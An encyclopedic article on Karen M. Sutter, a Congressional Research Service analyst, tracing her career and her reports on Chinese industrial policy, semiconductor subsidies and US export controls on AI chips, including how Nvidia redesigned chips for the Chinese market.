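# Karen M. Sutter: career and work at the Congressional Research Service

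## Education and career before the Congressional Research Service

Karen M. Sutter is an analyst of China's economy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of the US Congress. Her title is Specialist in Asian Trade and Finance, and she covers China's industrial policy (government direction and funding to build up chosen industries), its semiconductor makers, and US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. These controls determine which artificial intelligence (AI) chips Chinese firms can legally buy from American suppliers, and which machines they can buy to make their own. A CRS report is often the quickest way to learn what the controls cover and how Beijing funds its chipmakers. Before CRS, Sutter worked on China for think tanks, a business association, the CIA, the Treasury and the US Air Force.

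### What CRS does

CRS is part of the Library of Congress and serves the members and committees of Congress and their staff. In 2006–2008, and again in 2013, its Asia Section had only ten people to cover everything from South Asia to the Pacific Islands, according to *Mark Manyin*, the Korea Economic Institute's profile of the section's head in those years.

Federal law requires CRS to help Congress "without partisan bias". In practice, an analyst may present the arguments for and against tighter chip controls and list lawmakers' options, usually under a heading such as "Issues for Congress", but may not recommend one. Readers outside Congress sometimes miss that an analyst who writes that Congress could consider a measure is not endorsing it.

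Two kinds of paper matter most for Sutter's work. A CRS Report is a long study with full references and a number beginning with R. An In Focus is a briefing of about two pages for readers with little time, and its number begins with IF. CRS often revises an In Focus for years under one number, so its text and even its author can change, and citations need to include the date. For example, Sutter was the author of IF10256, *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Relations*, by August 2020, when the Congressional Research Service (2020) referred readers to it in another briefing on Taiwan. Since 2018, the law has required CRS to publish its non-confidential reports online, which gives the public access to papers written for congressional offices.

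### Education and think-tank work

Sutter graduated from the University of Virginia and earned an M.A. in International Studies at the University of Washington, where she was a Henry M. Jackson Fellow. She has worked and studied in Beijing, Taipei and Strasbourg, and speaks Mandarin and French. The fullest account is a one-paragraph biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and a U.S. Chamber of Commerce event page carries the same text. The biography has no dates, so the years of her degrees and time abroad are uncertain.

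Her earliest listed employers are the National Bureau of Asian Research, a Seattle institute that studies Asia for policymakers, and the Asia Society, a New York organisation for education and exchange. The biography does not give her job titles or the order of the two jobs.

Sutter then appears as director of the Asia program at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. The Atlantic Council (2002) described an example of such work in a paper on US-China relations. A delegation of former officials and specialists met diplomats, military attachés and American business people in Taipei and one other city. The delegation presented a written account of the meetings to senior US officials in connection with President Bush's trip to Asia that February, and a standing committee of the Council then discussed it. Bonnie L. Coe was director of the Council's Atlantic-Pacific program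 by that time. It is unclear when Sutter's term began and ended.

### The US-China Business Council

By early 2000, the first firm date in her career, Sutter was director of Business Advisory Services at the US-China Business Council in Washington. The China Business Review, the Council's magazine, describes the Council as a nonprofit, nonpartisan trade association for around 280 American companies doing business in China. Business Advisory Services is its research arm. The US-China Business Council's *Kyle Sullivan*, a biography of a later head, describes the job as overseeing research and analysis for members. In its advertising, the US-China Business Council (2000) offered members quick answers to urgent questions and rapid research into any China business issue. Sutter's clients included Fortune 500 companies, so she would have heard early and in detail what went wrong for American firms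 in China.

The Council also lobbied, and in 2000 it campaigned for permanent normal trade relations, which would end the yearly congressional review of China's trade status once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Robert Kapp, the Council's president, argued that Beijing had promised in return to stop making foreign firms hand over production technology as a condition of entry. The bill passed the House by 237 to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15. In *Effects and Consequences of an Emerging China*, testimony to the Senate from around the Council's 30th anniversary, Kapp offered the Council to Congress as a source of dispassionate and accurate information. The Council did have that information, but it also had members with money in China. Sutter's articles from these years need to be read with that in mind, although the magazine stated that its articles did not reflect Council policy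 unless marked as doing so.

Three of those articles came out within a year. The first, in the March–April 2000 issue of the China Business Review, covered Chinese rules on encryption, the scrambling of data to keep it private. An order in October 1999 and an interim rule in November created a new regulator, the State Encryption Management Commission. Companies had until 31 January 2000 to register their encryption software. The regulator could inspect how they used it, and the rules appeared to ban the sale of foreign encryption products. Sutter called the rules vague and broad, "perhaps deliberately". They set no threshold for encryption strength and made no exception for mass-market goods.

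She attributed the rules to a combination of commercial interests and security fears. Chinese agencies were competing for the power to regulate online commerce and the money that came with it, while many in China believed that foreign products contained "back doors" for outsiders. She expected officials to treat the first months as a comment period and then clarify the rules. They did so in March 2000, when the commission limited the requirement to products whose core function is encryption, which exempted ordinary phones and software.

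In "Taiwan's New Face", published in the May–June 2000 issue of the China Business Review, Sutter predicted continuity after Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency and ended the Kuomintang's long rule. Many feared a clash with Beijing because Chen's party leaned towards independence. Sutter based her prediction mostly on the constraints on both sides. Chen had won 39.3 percent of the vote, the Kuomintang controlled the legislature, and Washington was pressing for moderation. Beijing, despite its threats, depended heavily on Taiwanese investment. She expected Chen to use his inaugural address to buy time, and he did, promising not to declare independence so long as Beijing had no intention of using force.

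She was less accurate about the timing of trade developments, expecting Taiwan to enter the WTO by the end of 2000. It joined in January 2002. She correctly expected direct transport links with the mainland to come slowly, largely for national security reasons. Regular direct flights and shipping began only in 2008. The article also reported that Taiwan's outgoing government was quietly considering a WTO clause that would let it keep mainland investors out of financial services and information technology, and that local firms with their own ambitions on the mainland might object. Sutter also advised Washington to keep to its "one China" policy, the kind of advice a CRS author may not give. Her employer was campaigning for permanent normal trade relations, and she listed a congressional vote against them among the events that could upset the calm.

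The longest of the three, "Investors' Growing Pains", ran to eight pages in the November–December 2000 issue of the China Business Review. It covered the legal form of foreign businesses in China, which largely determined who controlled the technology. A foreign company could share a venture with a Chinese partner or, where the rules allowed, own it outright. Since 1979 foreign firms had signed 201,848 contracts for equity joint ventures, twice as many as for wholly owned companies, but by 1997–1999 wholly owned companies made up nearly half of new contracts. Sutter attributed this to companies' desire for control. Without a partner, a company could make its own decisions and guard its secrets, and most investments that involved secret formulas or processes took this form.

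Beijing had been lukewarm about wholly owned companies because they passed less technology and know-how to Chinese counterparts. According to Sutter, it accepted them because it needed the investment and because Chinese partners could not raise their share of the capital in a tight credit market. A wholly owned company still had to export half its output or qualify as a high-technology enterprise, a term loose enough that many firms negotiated that status. Foreign partners in joint ventures could often get better terms, including cheaper utilities and inputs, in return for technology.

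She also warned readers not to equate ownership share with control. Most major decisions in a joint venture required the board's unanimous consent, so some foreign partners that owned 95 percent were still subject to a Chinese veto. Other foreign partners held a minority stake but ran the whole business because the contract allowed it. A sidebar on venture capital described investors who took passive stakes of 10 to 49 percent through offshore holding companies, partly to enter sectors that China had closed to direct foreign investment, such as telecommunications. Officials often tolerated such experiments and later rewrote the law, not always to the investor's benefit.

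The article is a guide for companies and treats the loss of know-how as a business cost. Foreign firms had opened more than 34 research centres in China by the end of 1999, at a tenth of the American price, and Sutter noted that local firms were increasingly poaching their staff. She did not discuss what this might mean for the United States as a whole. She was less optimistic about China's WTO membership than the Council was in its campaign. She expected membership to bring important opportunities, but thought China's investment structures would probably not change fast or deeply enough to satisfy investors.

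She was more hopeful about China's general direction, calling herself "relatively optimistic" in the Stanley Foundation's *China's Security and Economic Interests* (2001), a radio programme broadcast that January. She said progress would not be linear, but that China's leaders broadly agreed on the need to keep opening and reforming the economy and would continue to do so. In 2002 the journal *Asian Survey* published Sutter's "Business Dynamism Across the Taiwan Strait", on what commerce between Taiwan and the mainland implied for relations between the two governments.

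### The CIA, the Treasury and the Air Force

Sutter then moved into government. According to an apparently earlier biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, she had 30 years of experience, 15 of them at the CIA. She was a senior analyst on China and advised US leaders on what economic, political and technological developments in Asia meant for national security. CIA analysts combine secret reporting with open sources and, like CRS staff, are supposed to explain and forecast without recommending a policy. An economic analyst there could see dealings between Chinese officials and companies that no trade association would hear about. The agency rarely publishes such work under analysts' names, so these years add little to her public record.

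Karen Sutter could be confused with Robert Sutter, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, because they share a surname and two employers. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he worked for CRS, the CIA, the State Department and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee between 1968 and 2001, and directed CRS's Foreign Affairs and National Defense Division. Older CRS reports on China by "Sutter" are probably his.

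At the Treasury she held two advisory posts, as Special Advisor to the Assistant Secretary for International Markets and Investment and as senior policy adviser to the deputy assistant secretary who handled investment security. The second post put her close to investment screening, the government's review of investments that may harm national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, conducts these reviews.

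A CFIUS case usually starts when the buyer and the American business file a notice of their deal. The committee has 45 days to review it and can add a 45-day investigation. Intelligence agencies assess the threat from the buyer. The committee weighs that threat against the weak points of the American business and the damage the buyer could do by exploiting them. It can then clear the deal or attach conditions, such as keeping the buyer away from certain data. Otherwise, it can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and who alone can block the deal. Companies often withdraw before the president decides.

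Much of the work is identifying the ultimate buyer. A state body may own a Chinese fund through several layers, and a small stake may come with a board seat or access to unpublished designs. CFIUS therefore defines control as the power to decide important matters, regardless of the size of the stake. In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's authority to some investments that don't give the investor control, where the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Sutter had asked similar questions in 2000 about joint ventures, in which investment went in the opposite direction. Her biographies don't mention specific cases, so her part in any particular decision is unknown.

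At the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, Sutter was Director of Strategy and Analysis. The office studies commercial and financial data for risks to the companies and technologies the Air Force relies on, such as a foreign investor in a small supplier or a part available only from one foreign source. CFIUS learns of most deals through filings, while the office's analysts start from the supply chain and look for foreign investment, including investments made years earlier.

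The order of these jobs is only partly clear. The Chamber's biography lists the Air Force post and the Treasury post on international markets as her most recent before CRS and places the CIA earlier, but it gives no dates, and the jobs may have overlapped. She was still at the Business Council in January 2001 and was writing for CRS by August 2020, so all her work for the three agencies fell between those dates.

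## Joining CRS and writing on China's industrial plans

Sutter was at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) by 19 November 2019, when a new version of *U.S.-China Trade and Economic Relations* (2019), an In Focus numbered IF11284, carried her name. She had probably arrived that summer or autumn. Wayne M. Morrison, who was Specialist in Asian Trade and Finance before her, still used the title on 19 June in *U.S. Trade Friction with China Intensifies* (2019). Andres Schwarzenberg wrote the first two versions of IF11284, dated 7 August and 12 September. In the first, he credited earlier work by Morrison, whom he described as a "former" specialist.

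Library records can give misleading dates for Sutter's papers. Texas A&M University's catalogue lists her as main author of IF10964, the CRS In Focus on Made in China 2025, and dates it to 2019. Made in China 2025 is Beijing's 2015 plan to move up in advanced manufacturing and rely less on foreign firms. Morrison wrote the August 2018 version of the In Focus, and he also signed CRS's *The Made in China 2025 Initiative* on 12 April 2019. Sutter had taken over by August 2020. The catalogue also dates Sutter and Sutherland's *COVID-19* to 2019, although the disease wasn't named until February 2020.

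Sutter took over Morrison's job title and subjects, including US-China trade, on which he had written an earlier In Focus. Her first version of IF11284 already differed considerably from Schwarzenberg's. Schwarzenberg had written that the Trump administration and some members of Congress "charge" Beijing with using subsidies and technology mandates to protect its firms. Sutter wrote, without attributing the claim to others, that China's industrial policies seek the transfer of foreign know-how. She also added Chinese firms' access to American capital markets, and military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

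Her other early papers covered a wide range of subjects. In January 2020 she explained the new trade deal between Washington and Beijing in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Signs Phase One Trade Deal with China* (2020). She wrote a general primer on US-China relations with Susan Lawrence (Lawrence and Sutter's *China primer*), a briefing on export controls with Christopher Casey (Sutter and Casey's *U.S. export controls and China*), and a long report on the American chip industry with two coauthors. She also wrote papers on Taiwan's trade and China's supply chains. Much of her work is revising existing papers, and one of them, IF11284, had reached its 36th version by August 2026.

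### How trade becomes technology transfer

Technology transfer is the movement of know-how from one firm or country to another, by sale, partnership, requirement or theft. *Foreign Technology Transfer Through Commerce*, Sutter's chapter in Hannas and Tatlow's *China's Quest for Foreign Technology Beyond Espionage* (2021), covers transfer through business. She argued that Beijing identifies the foreign technologies it lacks and uses trade and investment to get them. As China's market grew, Beijing sought more advanced and specialised technology, which raised the costs and risks for foreign firms. She also wrote that China has distorted the normal use of antidumping, antitrust, standards and procurement rules since it joined the WTO in 2001.

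Most governments have such rules, so it can be hard to prove that Beijing is misusing them in any one case. An antidumping duty offsets unfairly cheap imports, but it also gives a foreign supplier a reason to build a factory in China. A technical standard can favour patents that Chinese firms own, and a state hospital can prefer equipment made locally. Sutter gave an antitrust example in the CRS report *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021). In 2015 China fined the American chip company Qualcomm $975 million. It also required Qualcomm to license its essential 3G and 4G patents to Chinese companies and to form a joint venture with the Guizhou provincial government to make server chips.

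In 2000 Sutter had treated the loss of know-how as a problem for each company to manage, but by 2021 she was describing a state strategy. Reviewers of Hannas and Tatlow's book disagreed about its depth. Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, called it "deeply researched and sophisticated". D. Mitch recommended it in the journal *CHOICE*, but found that the chapters read like intelligence briefs, were often light on analysis and all aimed to draw attention to the threat. Both were judging the whole 18-chapter book.

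In the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (IF11284, August 2026 version), Sutter used the C-919 airliner to show how the process works. The Chinese government controls or influences the purchase, financing and price of aircraft, one of the top American exports to China. A supplier that refuses the government's terms therefore risks losing a very large customer. To meet those terms, some American firms formed partnerships with Chinese state firms, transferred advanced technology to them and helped develop the single-aisle C-919. The last step Sutter described is replacing the foreign firms, which fill China's gaps at first. Chinese plans set targets for doing this once domestic firms have the skills.

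*Made in China 2025*, a staff study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), traced the delays to the C-919 airliner. Its manufacturer, COMAC, promised a first flight in 2016 and first deliveries in 2019, but the jet first flew in 2017 and reached its first customer in 2023. COMAC delivered 13 in 2024, enough to meet 7 percent of domestic demand, short of the 10 percent target. Only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders, and COMAC had yet to test China's own engine on the aircraft. Still, a witness told the Commission that no other company had joined the "big jet club" in 80 years. Foreign technology helped China get the airliner into service, but a few foreign companies still guard the know-how China needs to build a competitive engine.

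### Four versions of one briefing

IF10964 is the best place to see how CRS's account of Chinese industrial policy has changed since 2018.

Morrison treated the plan mainly as an economic question in the Congressional Research Service's *The Made in China 2025 Initiative* (2018). He explained it partly as an attempt to escape the "middle-income trap", in which a developing country grows fast, then stalls when its early sources of growth run out. He reported critics' fears that the plan would distort world markets, but also gave the case against American tariffs, which could hurt American firms that depend on Chinese parts and might push Beijing towards more state control.

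Sutter dropped both the trap and the case against tariffs from the Congressional Research Service's *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies* (2020). She began with China's pursuit of "global civilian and military leadership" in advanced technologies, then described Beijing's use of tax and trade measures, forced joint ventures, subsidies, foreign acquisitions, technology licensing and the recruitment of foreign talent. She kept the Chinese officials' reply that the plan was open and its production targets were not mandatory.

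That reply is missing from the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and Industrial Policies* (2024), in which Sutter called the scale of the Chinese effort "unprecedented". The December 2022 version already opened with China's aim of global economic and technology leadership, and it used "PRC" (People's Republic of China) where the 2020 text had "Chinese". It also referred to concern among "many" members of Congress, which became "some" in 2024.

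The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) is more measured. The word "unprecedented" is gone, and the 2024 statement that "indigenous" innovation "often involves" acquiring and adapting foreign technology now reads "can involve". A new section compares China's advances with its gaps. China leads in solar panels, electric vehicles, communications equipment, drones, rail and shipbuilding, but it lags in advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations. It still relies on foreign firms for jet engines, high-end machine tools and industrial software.

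The figures changed too, especially those for government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies and often take a stake or a board seat.

| Version and title | Signed by | Guidance funds | Growth in US exports of chipmaking equipment to China since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, *The Made in China 2025 Initiative: Economic Implications for the United States* | Morrison | No total | No figure |
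| August 2020, *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies: Issues for Congress* | Sutter | 1,800 funds, valued at $426 billion in March 2018 | Threefold |
| December 2024, *Made in China 2025 and Industrial Policies: Issues for Congress* | Sutter | Almost 1,800 funds seeking $1.5 trillion, with $627 billion secured by 2020 | Nearly fivefold |
| June 2026, *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* | No signature on the web copy | No total | Nearly fourfold |

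The $426 billion and $627 billion figures are different measures from different dates, so the gap between them is not a growth rate. The later figure is more useful because it distinguishes the amount the funds wanted to raise from the amount they had raised, which was about 42 percent of the target. A comparison of the last two versions shows that CRS deleted that figure in 2026 without replacing it. The drop from nearly fivefold to nearly fourfold suggests that equipment sales had fallen from a peak, though the paper does not explain the change.

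The web copy of CRS's April 2026 paper on the latest Five-Year Plan is also unsigned. Sutter probably wrote both 2026 papers, since she wrote their predecessors and was still signing the trade paper that August.

### The 2021 report on chip policy

Sutter is the sole author of R46767, a much longer report on semiconductors from April 2021. She traced the policy to June 2014, when Beijing published a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, covering every stage of production. Domestic output was to meet 70 percent of China's demand by 2025. In 2019 the government set a new goal of 80 percent by 2030, counting chips that foreign firms make in China. Production in China then supplied about 16 percent of a $143.3 billion market.

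New rules in August 2020 and March 2021 used tax breaks to reward technical progress. They exempted production lines for chips of 28 nanometres or below from corporate income tax for ten years, and lines at 65 nanometres or below for five. (A smaller number generally means a more advanced chip.) Foreign companies could also qualify, but they had to register patents in China, five for a materials or packaging firm and ten for an equipment maker. The patents had to belong to a legally separate business in China that had no owner or controller abroad.

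The patents also needed government approval, which let officials decide what know-how a company would hand over. Sutter thought the arrangement might break the January 2020 trade deal, in which China had promised not to make technology transfer a condition of receiving advantages.

She argued more broadly that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips still relied on foreigners. China gave tax and tariff preferences only to imported goods that it could not make itself. Production equipment can account for half of a chip factory's capital spending, and much of it came from American companies. In 2017 a state-backed leasing company agreed to provide $1.2 billion for imported machines at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Taiwan had reportedly lost about 3,000 chip engineers to China since 2015. Chinese firms also looked for channels that Washington had not restricted, such as research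 centres abroad and RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors.

Sutter gave an estimate of $150 billion for state support of China's chip industry. She described it in one place as money that a national chip fund was meant to channel and in another as money the government had already channelled. The figure is probably too high for money already channelled by 2021. Blaugher and colleagues found that all state-led chip investment since 2014, central and provincial, had passed $150 billion by 2024, and that the national fund had raised about $94 billion.

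### Two Five-Year Plans

A Five-Year Plan is the Chinese government's top-level statement of its economic and technology priorities. Sutter and Michael Sutherland, a CRS trade analyst, wrote the Congressional Research Service's *China's 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) two months before China's legislature was due to ratify the plan, so they worked from Party documents and speeches. They focused on "dual circulation", President Xi Jinping's policy of building up domestic industry while keeping access to foreign markets and technology. They warned against reading the policy as a simple turn inward, quoting an April 2020 speech in which Xi said he wanted to use China's market to "deepen global dependence on China".

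They expected Beijing to seek technology through basic research, open-source projects and overseas laboratories, where export controls did not apply. They also expected it to make more use of standards, antitrust and patent rules, all of which China had put under one powerful regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, in 2018. The paper described $1.4 trillion as stimulus for digital infrastructure such as 5G networks and smart cities, but Sutter's chip report three months later described the same sum as an allocation for strategic industries, including semiconductors.

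The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (April 2026) came out after China's legislature had approved the new plan, and the paper is much more specific. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology. AI, which was one item in a list of sectors in 2021, now has its own entry, with robotics, intelligent vehicles, drones, machinery and brain-computer interfaces. AI models appear under digital infrastructure, next to national computing and data networks, and the emphasis is on using AI in industry. Beijing also wants to create a global AI organisation and shape technical standards.

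The plan aims for self-reliance in basic software, industrial software and the tools for designing and making chips. Its chip priorities include older and advanced types, along with optoelectronic chips, which use both light and electricity. China depends on the United States, Europe and Japan for software and chips, so the plan leaves a role for foreign research and commercial ties.

The 2026 paper also covers the strategy's drawbacks in more detail. Beijing tries to create demand by increasing supply, which has already worsened overcapacity and dependence on exports. Foreign direct investment in China has been falling since 2021, which is a problem because the strategy needs foreign companies to bring their know-how.

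### How well the plans have worked

Sutter explains Beijing's methods in more detail than their results. Blaugher and colleagues measured the results of Made in China 2025 against the more than 250 targets in a 2015 technical roadmap. They found that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. It did well in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines, ships and space equipment, but fell short in chips, aircraft, machine tools and farm machinery.

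Technology transfer accounts for part of the difference. In high-speed rail, Beijing required foreign companies to form joint ventures with Chinese train makers. The companies agreed in order to get a share of a huge market, and they helped create their main competitor. Beijing could not do this with advanced chips, because a few companies held the key know-how and China's export factories needed foreign chips too much for Beijing to threaten to shut those companies out. US-led export controls later made getting the technology harder. Sutter's account of the method fits both cases, but the method works only when the foreign company is the more dependent side.

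The state was also less consistent than a two-page briefing can show. Local governments cut their support for machine-tool makers when robots became the priority, and some toolmakers went bankrupt. Chinese firms ended up with about a third of the domestic market; the target was 80 percent.

The staff study adds context to two points in the June 2026 version of IF10964. According to the CRS paper, China has mostly localised production of agricultural equipment. Domestic machines have 90 percent of the overall market, but foreign brands hold about 80 percent of the high end. CRS also puts China's share of world manufacturing at about 29 percent in 2023 but gives no earlier figure. The share was already 25.9 percent in 2015, so most of China's lead in manufacturing predates the plan.

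Dan Kim and John VerWey, semiconductor analysts whom Blaugher and colleagues quote, doubted the chip targets. In a 2019 paper for the US International Trade Commission, they found that the roadmap relied on "highly questionable assumptions and highly optimistic growth projections". China met 16.6 percent of its chip demand in 2020; the roadmap had called for half that year. Sutter cited other work by VerWey in her chip report, but she reported Beijing's goals of 70 and 80 percent without assessing whether China could reach them.

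Kim and VerWey's criticism is a reason to distrust the targets as forecasts and as a way to judge the policy. China missed its chip goals but still raised its share of the world's capacity to make older types of logic chips from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

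## Reports on chips, AI and export controls

US export controls are one reason China has fallen short in advanced chips. Sutter has written about them since August 2020, when the Congressional Research Service (CRS) published the first version of *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* (IF11627). She wrote that version with Ian F. Fergusson, a CRS trade specialist. By March 2022, Christopher Casey had replaced him as co-author.

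### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled technologies. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on where the item is going, who will use it and for what. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part in licensing decisions.

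BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to sell to a listed company, even for ordinary goods. BIS can still approve sales case by case, including those it has said it will deny by default.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in advanced chip production, needed American permission to make Huawei's chips because it used American tools. The rule works only as long as factories can't easily replace those tools.

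Sutter and Fergusson showed that the controls affected little trade. Of the $106.6 billion of goods the United States exported to China in 2019, $1.7 billion nominally needed a licence, but exemptions covered $1.2 billion of that, which left about 0.5 percent of exports. In the March 2022 version, Sutter and Casey found that $22.6 billion of the goods exported to China in 2020 were on the control list, and that 97.9 percent of these were shipped without a licence. Until 2020, BIS had waived many licences for civilian buyers in aerospace, computing and chips. Such waivers depend on officials being able to tell a civilian buyer from a military one, which Beijing's military-civil fusion policy makes difficult.

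BIS reviewed licence applications for China worth $112 billion in 2020, up from $6.9 billion in 2019, probably because companies on the Entity List needed licences for ordinary goods. It denied $471 million, or 0.4 percent by value. The briefing gives 2.2 percent, which may be the share by number of applications. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $61.4 billion for Huawei and $41.9 billion for the chipmaker SMIC. Actual sales were probably much lower, since all US exports to China in 2020 totalled $124.6 billion.

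### The CHIPS Act and the 28-nanometre gap

Congress tried a different approach in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion, mostly to build up chip production and research in the United States. In *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*, Sutter, Sargent and Singh (2023) found that this was large by American standards but small compared with the total support from other governments. South Korean and Singaporean subsidies cut the cost of owning a chip factory by 25 to 30 percent, and South Korean industry had announced plans to spend $450 billion through 2030.

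They put Chinese government outlays at "an estimated $322 billion to date", but their footnote shows that this is a sum of announcements: the $150 billion that Sutter had cited in 2021 for a first national fund, $29 billion for a second, and a $143 billion package that Reuters had reported as a plan. They also cited a Bloomberg report that the package might be on hold. By August 2026 Sutter was using a more cautious description, "over $150 billion in announced state funding", in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

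According to the 2023 report, factories in China met 16.7 percent of the country's demand for chips in 2021. Chinese-owned companies accounted for 6.6 percentage points of that, and foreign companies accounted for the other 10.1.

The three analysts also identified a mismatch between American and Chinese rules. A company that takes CHIPS Act money may not make chips below 28 nanometres in China for ten years. The United States therefore treats 28 nanometres as old technology, while China treats it as advanced and gives it the most generous tax break. Industry experts told CRS that each new generation of chips reuses about 80 percent of the technology of the one before, so a company that masters 28 nanometres has a base for making more advanced chips. The analysts acknowledged that this move is still difficult and expensive.

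China's share of chips between 28 and 65 nanometres rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 31.5 percent in 2023, according to Sutter's August 2026 paper. The US Trade Representative ruled in December 2025 that Chinese practices justified tariffs on such chips, then proposed a rate of zero until June 2027 while it sought a trade deal.

### From named companies to a whole country

Sutter's fullest account of the controls is R48642, *U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors*, which she wrote alone. She published it on 22 August 2025 and expanded it on 19 September. Congress.gov still listed the September version in March 2026, and she was referring readers to the report as late as August 2026.

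The first Trump administration mostly restricted individual companies, adding Huawei, SMIC and others to the Entity List. The Biden administration added more names to the list but also restricted exports of certain technologies to China as a whole. In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such equipment, later agreed to similar restrictions.

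BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which brought South Korean memory makers in China under the new controls.

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could buy advanced chips through approved data centres, up to a limit on computing power for each company in each country. BIS would normally deny licences for exports to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed American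 models.

The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, noted that BIS had stopped enforcing it but had not formally removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. Older licence requirements for chips sold to companies headquartered in China remained.

Sutter wrote that the new administration had both tightened and loosened export controls. BIS listed 65 more Chinese organisations in March and September 2025. It also told makers of chip-design software that they needed export licences for China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

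### Where the gaps are

Sutter's main finding is that BIS left gaps by aiming its controls at particular companies, performance levels and parts of the industry. A company can reorganise to avoid controls that apply to it by name. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some research teams and technology to Honor. BIS didn't list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

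Other companies were never on the list. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American chipmaking equipment in September 2025. Some of the companies BIS listed that month had allegedly passed controlled equipment to SMIC. BIS kept AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, on a list of trusted buyers until December 2024, which let American suppliers ship it approved items without individual licences.

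One proposed remedy was to apply the restrictions to subsidiaries automatically. BIS issued a rule in 2025 that extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The United States then suspended the rule until November 2026 in exchange for a pause in new Chinese controls on rare earths, according to Debevoise's *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026). Ownership rules would cover many shell companies, but not a business like Honor once Huawei had sold it.

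Chinese companies also have time to stockpile, because BIS takes months to write a rule and general licences can allow sales to continue after it takes effect. Exporters are liable only for what they knew about the end use, so they have little reason to ask difficult questions. In a simpler case, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that BIS had listed ten years earlier.

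Equipment exports show how much the gaps were worth to American suppliers. Direct US sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024. Even after the October 2022 rules, sales in 2024 were three times their 2014 level. The figures exclude American equipment sold through third countries, so part of the fall may have come from suppliers rerouting their sales.

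Another possible explanation for the change from "nearly fivefold" to "nearly fourfold" in CRS's briefings is that both phrases describe the same rise. Sales in 2021 were almost five times those of 2014, an increase of almost 400 percent.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Sutter's clearest example of the problem with performance limits is Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Each time BIS restricted its chips, Nvidia designed new ones for China that fell just outside the rules.

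| US restriction | Chips affected | Nvidia's next chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | H20, L20, L2 |
| April 2025 | H20 | B30 and RTX Pro 6000D, in development |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia slowed the data links in its A800 and H800 chips but left most of the processing power intact. Slower links matter because developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly share results, but the A800 and H800 were still good enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

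Sutter wrote that Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second for both chips. Those figures are correct for the A100 and A800, but they understate how much Nvidia reduced the H100's speed to meet the rule. Nvidia's specifications list 900 gigabytes per second for the main server version of the H100, so the H800 lost more than half its link speed.

In 2023 BIS closed this route by basing its limits on total processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area. The second measure makes it harder to get around the limits by combining several smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer working cores but fast memory, which the new limits did not cover. The H20 is weaker for training a model but well suited to inference (running a trained model), which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

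Sutter dates the H20 restriction to May 2025, but the Nvidia filing she cites is from 9 April, and Miller & Chevalier also place the new chip restrictions in April. The government reversed its decision in July. By August BIS had licensed the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

### Beijing's conditions

Chinese regulators can review mergers between foreign companies that do business in China, and Sutter described how they use this power to secure chip supplies. In 2020 Nvidia needed their approval to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to Sutter, the regulators required Nvidia to let Chinese customers, distributors and manufacturers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, the chips used for AI.

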